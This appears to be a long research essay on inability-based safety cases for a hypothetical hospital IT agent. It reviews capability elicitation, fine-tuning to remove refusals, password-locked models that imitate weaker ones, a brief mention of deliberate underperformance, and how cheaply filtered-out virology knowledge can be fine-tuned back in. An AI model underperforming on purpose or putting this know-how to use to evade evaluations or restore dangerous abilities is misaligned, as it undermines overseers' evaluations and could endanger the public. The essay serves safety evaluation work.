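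Real results follow a similar pattern. On AISI's simulated network, the average number of completed steps rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, while complete takeovers rose from none to three. ExploitBench divides exploitation into 16 abilities. When the scaffold prompted the models to keep trying, the average number of abilities demonstrated per attempt rose from 5.56 for Opus 4.8 to 10.14 for Opus 5. That average less than doubled, but the number of full exploits rose about fiftyfold.

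Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation makes jumps in ability easier to foresee but no less dangerous. An intruder who takes over a hospital's network does the same harm whether the underlying skills improved gradually or suddenly. Developers should therefore record how much of an attack a model completes, and treat a model that reliably completes half of one as a warning that its successor may complete the whole attack.

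Snell and colleagues suggested another early warning in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They found that models fine-tuned on a task rise above chance at a smaller size than models that are only prompted, and that using more fine-tuning examples lowers that size further. By measuring this shift in small models, they could sometimes predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would manage the task without fine-tuning.

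The hospital agent's developer could try something similar before its supplier replaces the base model. The developer would fine-tune the current agent on practice break-ins inside an isolated network and see whether it began to succeed. Success would suggest that the next base model might manage break-ins without that fine-tuning. Failure would be weaker evidence that it could not, because Snell and colleagues tested their method on ordinary benchmarks such as school mathematics, and within families of similar models. The supplier's next model may use new data and training methods as well as more computing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its misalignment assessment, even though Anthropic has far more information about its own models than a customer does.

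## Why a failed test may not show a missing ability

Premise 3 of the hospital developer's argument is that the agent failed its tests because it lacks the ability, not because the testers did a poor job of eliciting it. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between a model's recorded test performance and what the same model can do when better elicited.

To succeed at a practice break-in, the agent has to understand the request, agree to attempt it, have suitable tools and enough computation, and leave its result in a form the scoring program accepts. If any of these goes wrong, it scores zero, as it would if it knew nothing about attacks. Smaller losses can multiply. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, if each of nine test settings lets a model show 95% of its capability, the model shows 63% under all nine together. At 90% each, it shows 39%. Real settings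 interact, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide.

### How low scores arise

The prompt alone can change a score greatly, in programming as well as mathematics. One model that Li, Pan and colleagues trained on puzzles scored 64.40 on MBPP's short programs with the standard prompt template for its model family and 3.00 with no template. Scoring bugs can also make a model look less able than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes one in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, that understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

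A model may also fail a test because it lacks the right tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, report that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw in software) in the original test. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several. Even a model that has the right tools may fail by misusing them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports that errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent tests.

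#### Computation and attempts

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a leading model allowed 2.5 million tokens per task had an 80% chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance of completing tasks that take a human about 14 hours. Around 8% of the tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. AISI estimates that the tokens needed grow roughly in proportion to human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. Suppose the hospital agent's testers set a limit that suits a ten-minute ticket, but a break-in would take an expert ten hours. The break-in takes 60 times as long, so it would need between 18 and 60 times as many tokens, and the agent would run out however skilled it was.

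Extra computation raises scores much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than testers usually allow. Scores rose by an average of 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, but by only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test. On AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. A low score on a cybersecurity test with a small token budget is therefore especially weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

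Models also did better when they could submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they did not. An attacker usually finds out whether an attempt to enter a server worked, so a realistic test would give the agent the same information. On HealthBench, repeated submissions added 14.2 points, although this figure is based on the best answer, and a user might not know which one that was.

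#### Refusals and lack of practice

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain. As released, it scored 0% on Gryphon Free Response, a set of questions about creating biological threats, but only because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a copy to stop refusing and gave it practice in biology. The copy then scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

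A model may also fail because it has never practised the task. The Qwen2.5 base model that Li, Pan and colleagues used scored 1.05 on CountDown, an arithmetic game in which the player must use every given number exactly once. After reinforcement learning on the game, it scored 76.61. The researchers found that the base model had trouble following the rule about using every number, so at least part of the low score came from poor instruction-following. It is less clear how much arithmetic skill the training added.

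A model might also underperform deliberately.

### Habits that look like weak transfer

Heavy training in one domain can give a model habits that make it fail elsewhere. Li, Pan and colleagues trained two versions of the same model on code and tested them on other subjects:

| Test | Base model | After code training | Instruction-following model | After code training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 56.40 | 50.80 | 69.00 | 72.00 |
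| CountDown | 1.05 | 0.04 | 24.35 | 22.59 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 17.86 | 13.85 | 10.14 | 17.57 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0.27 | 31.24 | 31.50 | 32.14 |

The base model got worse on every test except the zebra puzzles. After examining its answers, the researchers concluded that the rigid structure of the code examples had probably made its output less flexible. Its answers to other questions were inconsistently formatted, so the scoring program often couldn't extract them. The instruction-following model improved on every test except CountDown. A developer who tested only one version would have reported that code training damages mathematics or that it helps, depending on which version they chose.

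A model's test score can fall even when its ability rises. If *A* is the share of tasks a model can solve, and *e* is the share of its solutions that receive credit despite problems with format, tools and scoring, its score is *A* × *e*. For example, before training a model might be able to solve 50% of tasks and receive credit for 90% of those solutions, for a score of 45%. If training raises *A* to 60% but lowers *e* to 70%, the score falls to 42%. The measured transfer is then −3 points, although the model's ability rose by 10 points.

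The transfer ratio also understates transfer because a copy of the model trained in the target domain learns that domain's format and tools as well as its skills. A copy trained elsewhere doesn't get this practice, so it raises the ratio's denominator but not its numerator. CountDown may be an example. Training on DeepScaleR, a different set of mathematics problems, left the base model's CountDown score at 0.04, which implies no transfer, but the model may have become better at arithmetic while still breaking the game's rules. The developer could reduce this bias by giving every copy the same few examples from the target domain before scoring it.

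The hospital agent is used to closing tickets. On the practice server, it might read the logs, restart a service, mark the job as resolved and stop. It might also expect a technical manual that the test doesn't provide. Similarly, the agent that Xi and colleagues trained in BabyAI struggled in an online shop without a list of possible actions. The developer would record a failed attack and cite it as evidence of weak transfer. But these habits offer little protection, because an intruder could change them with a new prompt or scaffold, or with some fine-tuning.

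### Fine-tuning as a stronger test

Fine-tuning can address several of these problems at once. A few worked examples show the model the task, the answer format and how to use the tools, and also train it to comply. To find out how reliably this works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. The tasks included programming, mathematics, finding faults in code and multiple-choice questions.

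On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred. Demonstrations from one part of a locked domain often unlocked the rest, and fine-tuning on code could unlock mathematics when the researchers had locked both, even with different passwords. Demonstrations from a domain they had not locked worked poorly. If testers had no examples of attacks and fine-tuned the hospital agent on ordinary programming instead, they might miss an ability that a few real examples would bring out.

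When a weaker model wrote the demonstrations, the locked models often stayed well below their known ability. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, rewarding only correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden programming skill but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

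These locks may be easier to open than natural ones, because the researchers had trained the strong behaviour into the models just before hiding it. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. The experiments therefore show that fine-tuning can uncover hidden abilities, but not how many examples a developer would need to uncover a naturally hidden one.

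#### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues used fine-tuning to help OpenAI decide whether to release gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained one copy of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

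The biology copy learned to stop refusing and to use a web browser while working on biology problems. It also trained on finding errors that another model had inserted into protocols, the written instructions for experiments. The cybersecurity copy trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a terminal and standard attack tools. The researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

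The biology scores rose substantially, but the model was still worse than experts at debugging protocols, even with targeted training. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. In cybersecurity, the improvement on professional challenges was small enough to be due to chance. On simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions, added no more than four points.

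The two results differ mainly because the elicitation gap was smaller in cybersecurity than in biology. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and adding the browser. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. Most of its failures on those tasks came from general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and persisting with promising approaches. Better training of agents for ordinary work could fix those weaknesses, so the cybersecurity result gives little assurance about a later model.

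OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" threshold in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI released the model partly on this evidence.

#### What failure after fine-tuning establishes

If the hospital agent still failed after similar training, its developer would have good evidence that an attacker with comparable examples, tools and money would fail too. That is a limited form of claim 4, that the agent still couldn't break in after modest further training. It is much stronger than any claim the 20 failed attempts could support.

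An attacker with better resources might still succeed. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, though they thought doing so might have raised the scores further. They estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if given 367 attempts at each. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live hospital network probably could not.

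Barnett and Thiergart add that testers cannot fine-tune a model on attacks nobody has thought of, because they have no examples. This limit matters most for models that exceed human experts. For the hospital agent, known attacks are the more pressing worry, and testers have plenty of examples of those.

A fine-tuning run may also fail because the testers did it badly. The developer could check for this with Greenblatt and colleagues' method, by hiding a known skill behind a password in a copy of the agent and asking the testing team to recover the skill without the password. If the team couldn't, its failure to find any attacking skill would be weak evidence that the agent has none.

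### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Success after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the training revealed an ability or created one. Researchers debate a similar question about reinforcement learning, and they usually test it with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the trained model scores higher at one attempt but the original matches it at 256, training has mostly made existing solutions more frequent. If the trained model still scores higher at 256, it can probably solve problems that the original can't.

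Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, give evidence that small changes to a model's output account for much of the gain from reinforcement learning. Training raised a 4-billion-weight model's score on 120 competition mathematics problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, was alone enough to recover 35% of the gain.

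This doesn't mean that the original model could have done as well by itself, because the trained model chose the 4%, and simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit. The original model could carry out most of the reasoning but could not reliably make the few choices that directed it. Someone steering the hospital agent through an attack might similarly make a few decisions and leave the rest to the agent.

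Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to add abilities. In a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. The weight given to attempt *i* is

(*r*ᵢ − average *r*) / (standard deviation of *r* + a small constant)

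where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every attempt fails, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Suppose the hospital agent could break into a server once in 100 attempts. If training sampled its attempts in groups of eight, about 8% of the groups would contain a success to reinforce. If the agent could never break in, no amount of this training would help. A test of 20 attempts would usually produce no successes in either case.

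Cai and colleagues got past this limit by adding a small amount of teaching to reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they found problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher may have contributed as much to the new solutions as the reinforcement learning did, but an attacker with a few worked examples could use the same method.

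Current evidence suggests ordinary reinforcement learning on small models mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and can extend them when something helps the model succeed a first time. There is less evidence about large models. Both of these studies used mathematics and models with at most about 8 billion weights, but Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model that kept its lead over the original.

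Whether reinforcement learning reveals abilities or adds them affects how much the developer can infer from its training records. If it mostly reveals them, an agent whose post-training included no attacks still has whatever attacking skill the base model learned from the internet. The records are then weak evidence of inability, though the developer could look for the skill by giving the base model hundreds of attempts. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, leaving attacks out does deprive the agent of some attacking skill. But the help-desk training may have added skills that no test of the base model would reveal, and an intruder who copied the weights could add more. In either case, the developer needs to fine-tune and test the finished agent.

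### How much elicitation is enough

Testers can always try another prompt or another thousand examples. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) says there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". The paper considers requiring testers to put in more effort, adjusted for quality, than an attacker would, but calls this probably too conservative and a poor use of safety resources. It leaves the right amount as an open question.

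Barnett and Thiergart set a higher standard, arguing that a test can rule out misuse only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They are right about inability arguments, because those are claims about what attackers could do. Shah and colleagues' objection is stronger when a developer is deciding whether to add safeguards, because the developer can add them without first proving that the model is dangerous.

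Testers may not need to outspend attackers if they have better access. They can fine-tune a model that outsiders can only send prompts to, or use a version that never learned to refuse. This advantage disappears if an attacker steals the weights. The hospital's developer therefore needs a different standard for an intruder who has copied the model than for one who can only type requests into the ticket queue.

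Some organisations already tie elicitation to particular attackers. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* considers the attackers' technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. It calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are often inconsistent and carry over poorly between models and tasks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy of matching its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The assessment gives this policy a score of 75% because the developer doesn't specify those resources or how much computing it uses for fine-tuning.

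AISI is also working on minimum informative budgets, which it would set by checking whether extra computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. This is a useful rule for deciding when to stop, but a score can level off for reasons other than the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak improvement may come from their scaffold or from how they allocated computation. On HealthBench, more tokens barely raised scores, while more submissions raised them considerably. The hospital's testers would need to vary the prompt, tools, number of attempts and fine-tuning data, as well as the token limit, before treating a flat score as the limit of the model's ability.

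*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. The developer could still defend a claim about a named attacker with a stated budget and stated access to the model, but published research would offer little help. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full papers testing reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning mode was on, so a reader often can't tell whether a reported failure came from the model or from a setting.

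## Leaving a domain out of training, and fine-tuning it back in

The hospital developer's records don't cover pretraining. Domain exclusion would close that gap by removing all data on a dangerous subject before pretraining begins, which would make premise 1 true of all of training. Any ability the model then shows in that subject must have carried over from other subjects or come from data the filter missed.

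A low score in the excluded domain proves little by itself, because a model of that size might have done badly anyway. Researchers therefore train a second model of the same size on the unfiltered data. The difference between the two scores is the effect of the exclusion.

It is hard to know what a model never saw in training. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents that contained occasional French phrases, and users could still get basic French out of it. Text about a dangerous subject can be similarly scattered through documents about other things. Biological sequences are easier to sort because researchers usually know which organism each one came from, so the cleanest experiments use models trained on proteins and DNA.

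### Excluding viruses from protein models

A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as an ordinary language model learns from text. The training process hides some amino acids, and the model predicts them from the rest. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with the design of the widely used ESM-2 family.

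They defined six nested tiers of data to exclude:

- **Tier 0:** all viral proteins, plus close relatives of them found in other organisms
- **Tier 1:** all viral proteins
- **Tier 2:** proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi
- **Tier 3:** proteins from viruses that infect humans
- **Tier 4:** proteins from viral pathogens on official control lists
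- **Tier 5:** proteins from influenza A

They trained separate models for the tier 0, 1, 2 and 3 exclusions, and used the two narrowest tiers only to sort the test proteins. At 3 billion weights, they had the resources to train models for only the tier 0 and tier 1 exclusions. Even the broadest exclusion removed 4.8% of the sequences, and tier 3 removed about 0.1%.

Excluding viral proteins made every model worse at predicting hidden amino acids in them, and the loss grew at each step up in size. Performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed. The models also had to predict how mutations affect a protein, which the researchers checked against laboratory measurements. They scored agreement as a rank correlation, where 1 means that the model put the mutations in the right order and 0 means that its order was unrelated to the measurements. The table gives the improvement between the smallest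 and largest models:

| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on non-viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Without tier 1 | 0.071 | 0.231 |
| Share of the gain kept | 36% | 99% |

The 36% is similar to a transfer ratio, except that it measures the gain from making the model larger. A larger model did better on viral proteins even though its training data contained none, but it improved only about a third as much as viral data would have allowed. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%, and it comes from only one model for each combination of size and data.

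The exclusion clearly affected mutation predictions only in models with at least 650 million weights. A developer who had tried it on a smaller model would have concluded that it did nothing. In a third test, the models predicted which distant parts of a folded protein touch each other. Excluding tier 1 lowered the three largest models' scores on viral proteins by between 1.6 and 2.8 percentage points.

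The declines behind these averages differed widely between virus families. About 77.5% of the 3-billion-weight model's decline in predicting hidden amino acids came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best. Retroviruses were also the only family for which mutation predictions clearly got worse, and two other families showed almost no decline. A safety case that reported only the average would overstate the protection for those two families.

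When the researchers excluded only some viruses from the 650-million-weight model's training data, performance fell mostly on the excluded families, so skill with one family did not readily transfer to another. This is better evidence for premise 2 than the post-training comparisons, because the base model in those had probably been trained on the target domain during pretraining. But it covers only one kind of model and one kind of boundary, and virus families differ in ways that help-desk work and network attacks may not.

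### Buying the ability back

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. Average performance returned to the level of the unfiltered models at every size, after less than half a percent of the amount of data used in pretraining. At the price they assumed for computing, the most expensive recovery they report cost:

| Model size (weights) | Cost of recovery |
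|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Recovering the mutation predictions took even fewer resources. The fine-tuned models got slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than their improvement on viral proteins.

The filtered model also regained some ability without training on any viral data. After further training on measurements from non-viral proteins, the 3-billion-weight model's average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its gap to the unfiltered model, measured before the unfiltered model received the same training. On a separate set of viral measurements, such training closed 33% of the gap. Some of the improvement may have come from practice at the task, since the unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead. The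 cause matters less for premise 5 than the fact that an update containing nothing from the excluded domain can still raise performance there.

### Evo 2 and its excluded viruses

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they did this so that the model would not spread the ability to design human pathogens. The institute released the model's weights for anyone to download.

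As evidence that the exclusion had worked, Evo 2's developers reported that the model predicted the excluded genomes poorly and that its scores for mutations in human viruses had no correlation with laboratory measurements. When they prompted it for viral proteins, the results were effectively random. They also warned that post-training for a specific task "may circumvent this risk mitigation measure". The public announcement, Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), omitted the warning and said that the scientists had "ensured that the model would not return productive answers" about these pathogens. The tests supported that claim for the model as released, but readers of the announcement could easily think it held whatever a user did with the model.

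Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger claim in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, using a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others that were still absent from its training data.

Recovery depended on how closely the unseen viruses were related to those used for fine-tuning. When the unseen virus was another species in the same genus, the model predicted it about as well as the harmless DNA in its original training data after less than an hour of computing on one specialised chip. When the unseen viruses belonged to a different genus in the same family, recovery was much weaker. In one family, a measure of the model's prediction error fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless DNA. In another family, much longer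 training brought no significant improvement.

So a developer who excludes one dangerous species from the training data but leaves in its close relatives has excluded very little. Anyone defining a domain for a safety case needs to extend it to the point where transfer becomes weak, which may be well beyond the dangerous material.

Fine-tuning also raised Evo 2's average correlation on mutations in human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an unfiltered ESM-2 model. The compute would have cost about $115 at the hourly price Maiwald and colleagues used.

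More surprisingly, Wei and colleagues got almost the same result without changing the model. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that makes a prediction from a model's internal states, on a small share of the laboratory measurements. It reached a correlation of 0.159 on the rest. Evo 2 already contained relevant information about these mutations, presumably learned from other organisms, although its outputs had suggested that it contained none.

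The probe is itself trained on examples, so it needs a control. Wei and colleagues fitted a control probe to Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model with no training on DNA sequences. The Evo 2 probe did 52.8% better, which puts the Llama probe's correlation at about 0.10. Roughly two-thirds of the Evo 2 probe's correlation was therefore achievable without a model trained on DNA, so the remaining third is a better estimate of what Evo 2 contributed.

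Wei and colleagues caution that even the improved correlations are modest and that the model is "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes". There is also no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare the model with. Maiwald and colleagues raise the same problem about *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), another study that fine-tuned Evo 2. Both fine-tuning studies improved abilities that the exclusion was meant to prevent, but neither could measure how much ability the exclusion had removed.

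### Excluding knowledge from language models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary text and others on text with documents related to biological threats removed. Their strictest filter removed 8–9% of documents. They tested the models on questions about biology that is not very dangerous itself, as a proxy for weapons knowledge.

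The original multiple-choice test could not reliably show that a model lacked the knowledge, because picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version that scored each possible answer separately, so that the model could not compare them. On that version, the filtered models performed at chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

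The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times what methods that try to suppress knowledge after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those suppression methods. The protein result was different because permitted training helped there, probably because the permitted protein data involved almost the same task as the excluded data, while encyclopedia articles have little to do with virology.

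Supplying the knowledge at the time of use was much easier than fine-tuning it back in. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

Excluding data from training seems to work better on knowledge than on propensities. When other groups removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge.

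#### Larger models and finer filters

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping the rest of biology. They filtered individual tokens, so a document could lose a medical phrase and keep the rest of its text. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model with 1/7,000 of the training compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the compute.

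The effect grew with model size, as it did for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues report that *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) found the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In all these cases, the reason could simply be that a larger model learns more from the same data, so it loses more when that data is left out.

Exclusion worked better at 1.8 billion weights than at 61 million, but developers of leading models can't assume that this trend will continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from a few more supplied by a search tool. Their largest model is tiny by commercial standards, and even small increases in the filter's error rate made filtering much less effective.

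For the hospital agent, the main difficulty is choosing what to exclude. The developer's supplier could remove dangerous virology without making the agent worse at fixing printers, but the agent needs much of network security for its ordinary work. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right when the same information has good and bad uses. Exclusion is therefore more practical for weapons biology than for network attacks, where the developer needs it most.

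### The cost of recovery as a measure

These experiments suggest that asking whether a model has an ability is less useful than asking how many resources someone would need to give it that ability, including computing power, suitable data and the skill to use them.

The amount of fine-tuning data needed also helps to distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one. One good demonstration was often enough to unlock Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, while the filtered language models resisted fine-tuning on hundreds of millions of tokens. If the hospital agent needed a large collection of specialised examples before it could break into servers, it would be fair to say that the original agent lacked the ability, although an attacker could still supply them.

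Computing is usually the cheapest part of fine-tuning a domain back in. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the fine-tuning used against O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a short fine-tuning attack could run a longer one for little more. They expect data to be the obstacle, and note that the harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble, though they say the link between the effort spent on such data and the damage it could do is poorly understood.

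Maiwald and colleagues say that most of the relevant data for protein models is already public, so their $79 figure leaves out little that an attacker would have to pay for. The same figure would badly understate an attacker's costs in a domain whose data is secret or has never been written down.

Skill is the third thing an attacker needs to fine-tune a domain back in, and the level required may be falling fastest. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists help with removing safeguards from open biological models among the ways language models change the risk. It concludes that excluding data from training slows or deters attackers but does not block them when the model's weights and that data are both public.

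Whether larger models will be better protected is uncertain. In Maiwald and colleagues' study, the cost of recovery rose three- to sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion weights, while the model grew less than fivefold. If cost kept rising in proportion to size, recovery in a model with 300 billion weights would take roughly $5,000 to $8,000 of compute. This estimate is a crude extrapolation from small protein models, but it is far below the $1 million budget that OpenAI assumed for its hypothetical attacker.

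Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the fraction of data needed rose with model size. The two results are hard to compare because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. An attacker's effort depends on the absolute amount of fine-tuning required, so a safety case should report that amount and not only a fraction.

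### Open weights and hosted agents

An inability claim about an open-weight model must still hold after fine-tuning by anyone with suitable data, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The evidence from protein models and Evo 2 suggests that leaving a domain out of training is not enough to support that claim when the domain's data is public.

A hosted agent runs on the developer's computers, and its users can only send it text and files. If the hospital agent were hosted and its base model had been trained on no virology, a staff member could not recover that knowledge through prompting, as they might with a model that had only been trained to refuse. They also could not restore it with $79 of fine-tuning, unless the developer sold that service. Weak transfer to the excluded domain therefore protects against misuse by these users.

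An attacker could still supply the missing knowledge by attaching a document. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage, and much of a help-desk agent's work involves reading manuals and attachments. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage hardly needs the model to repeat it. This is reasonable for single facts, but less so for an agent that can combine many documents and act on them. The developer should therefore test the filtered agent both with and without the reference material that an attacker could plausibly find.

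Hosting also lets a developer offer different versions to different people. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a full one for trusted users. They found that a developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently without retraining from scratch. The method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* produces both versions by confining the sensitive knowledge to a small, removable part of the network. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping sensitive information out of the model and giving only trusted users access to a database that contains it.

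All of this depends on the weights staying on the developer's servers. If the hospital runs the agent on its own servers, the developer would need to show either that an intruder could not afford to fine-tune the domain back in, including the cost of the data, or, as a control argument, that the intruder could not copy the weights.

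## New tools, modifications and unfamiliar tasks after deployment

The hospital's developer tests the agent before the contract starts, but premise 5 requires the inability claim to hold for the whole year. Six kinds of change are likely in that time:

| Change | Example at the hospital | Can it raise ability in an untrained domain? |
|---|---|---|
| New tools and permissions | The agent gets a web browser and an administrator's account | Yes. A browser can supply missing knowledge. An account adds no skill, but lets the agent do more with the skill it has |
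| Better scaffold | A second copy of the model checks each plan | Yes, especially if the model already manages most of the steps |
| Memory | The agent keeps notes on past tickets | Yes. Notes on a failed attempt can improve the next one |
| More computation per task | The developer raises the token limit | Yes, especially on long tasks |
| Customer fine-tuning | The hospital trains the agent on its own tickets | Sometimes. Printer tickets may add little, but security repairs could add a lot |
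| Model update | The supplier replaces the base model | Yes, possibly by as much as between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview |

Only fine-tuning and updates alter the model's weights, so a developer who tracked changes by model version would miss the rest.

Memory makes repeated attempts more dangerous. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking into a server on each attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If its notes raised the success rate by one percentage point after each failure, that chance would be about 43%. Testers who wipe the notes between attempts would not see this increase.

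### Gains without retraining

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools, changing its prompts, adding a scaffold and choosing among several answers. They compared these methods by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches some score with an enhancement, and would have needed compute *C*′ to reach it without one, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

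Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Its compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, and learning to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute. Most of the enhancements in the review had a gain above 5 on some test, and fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

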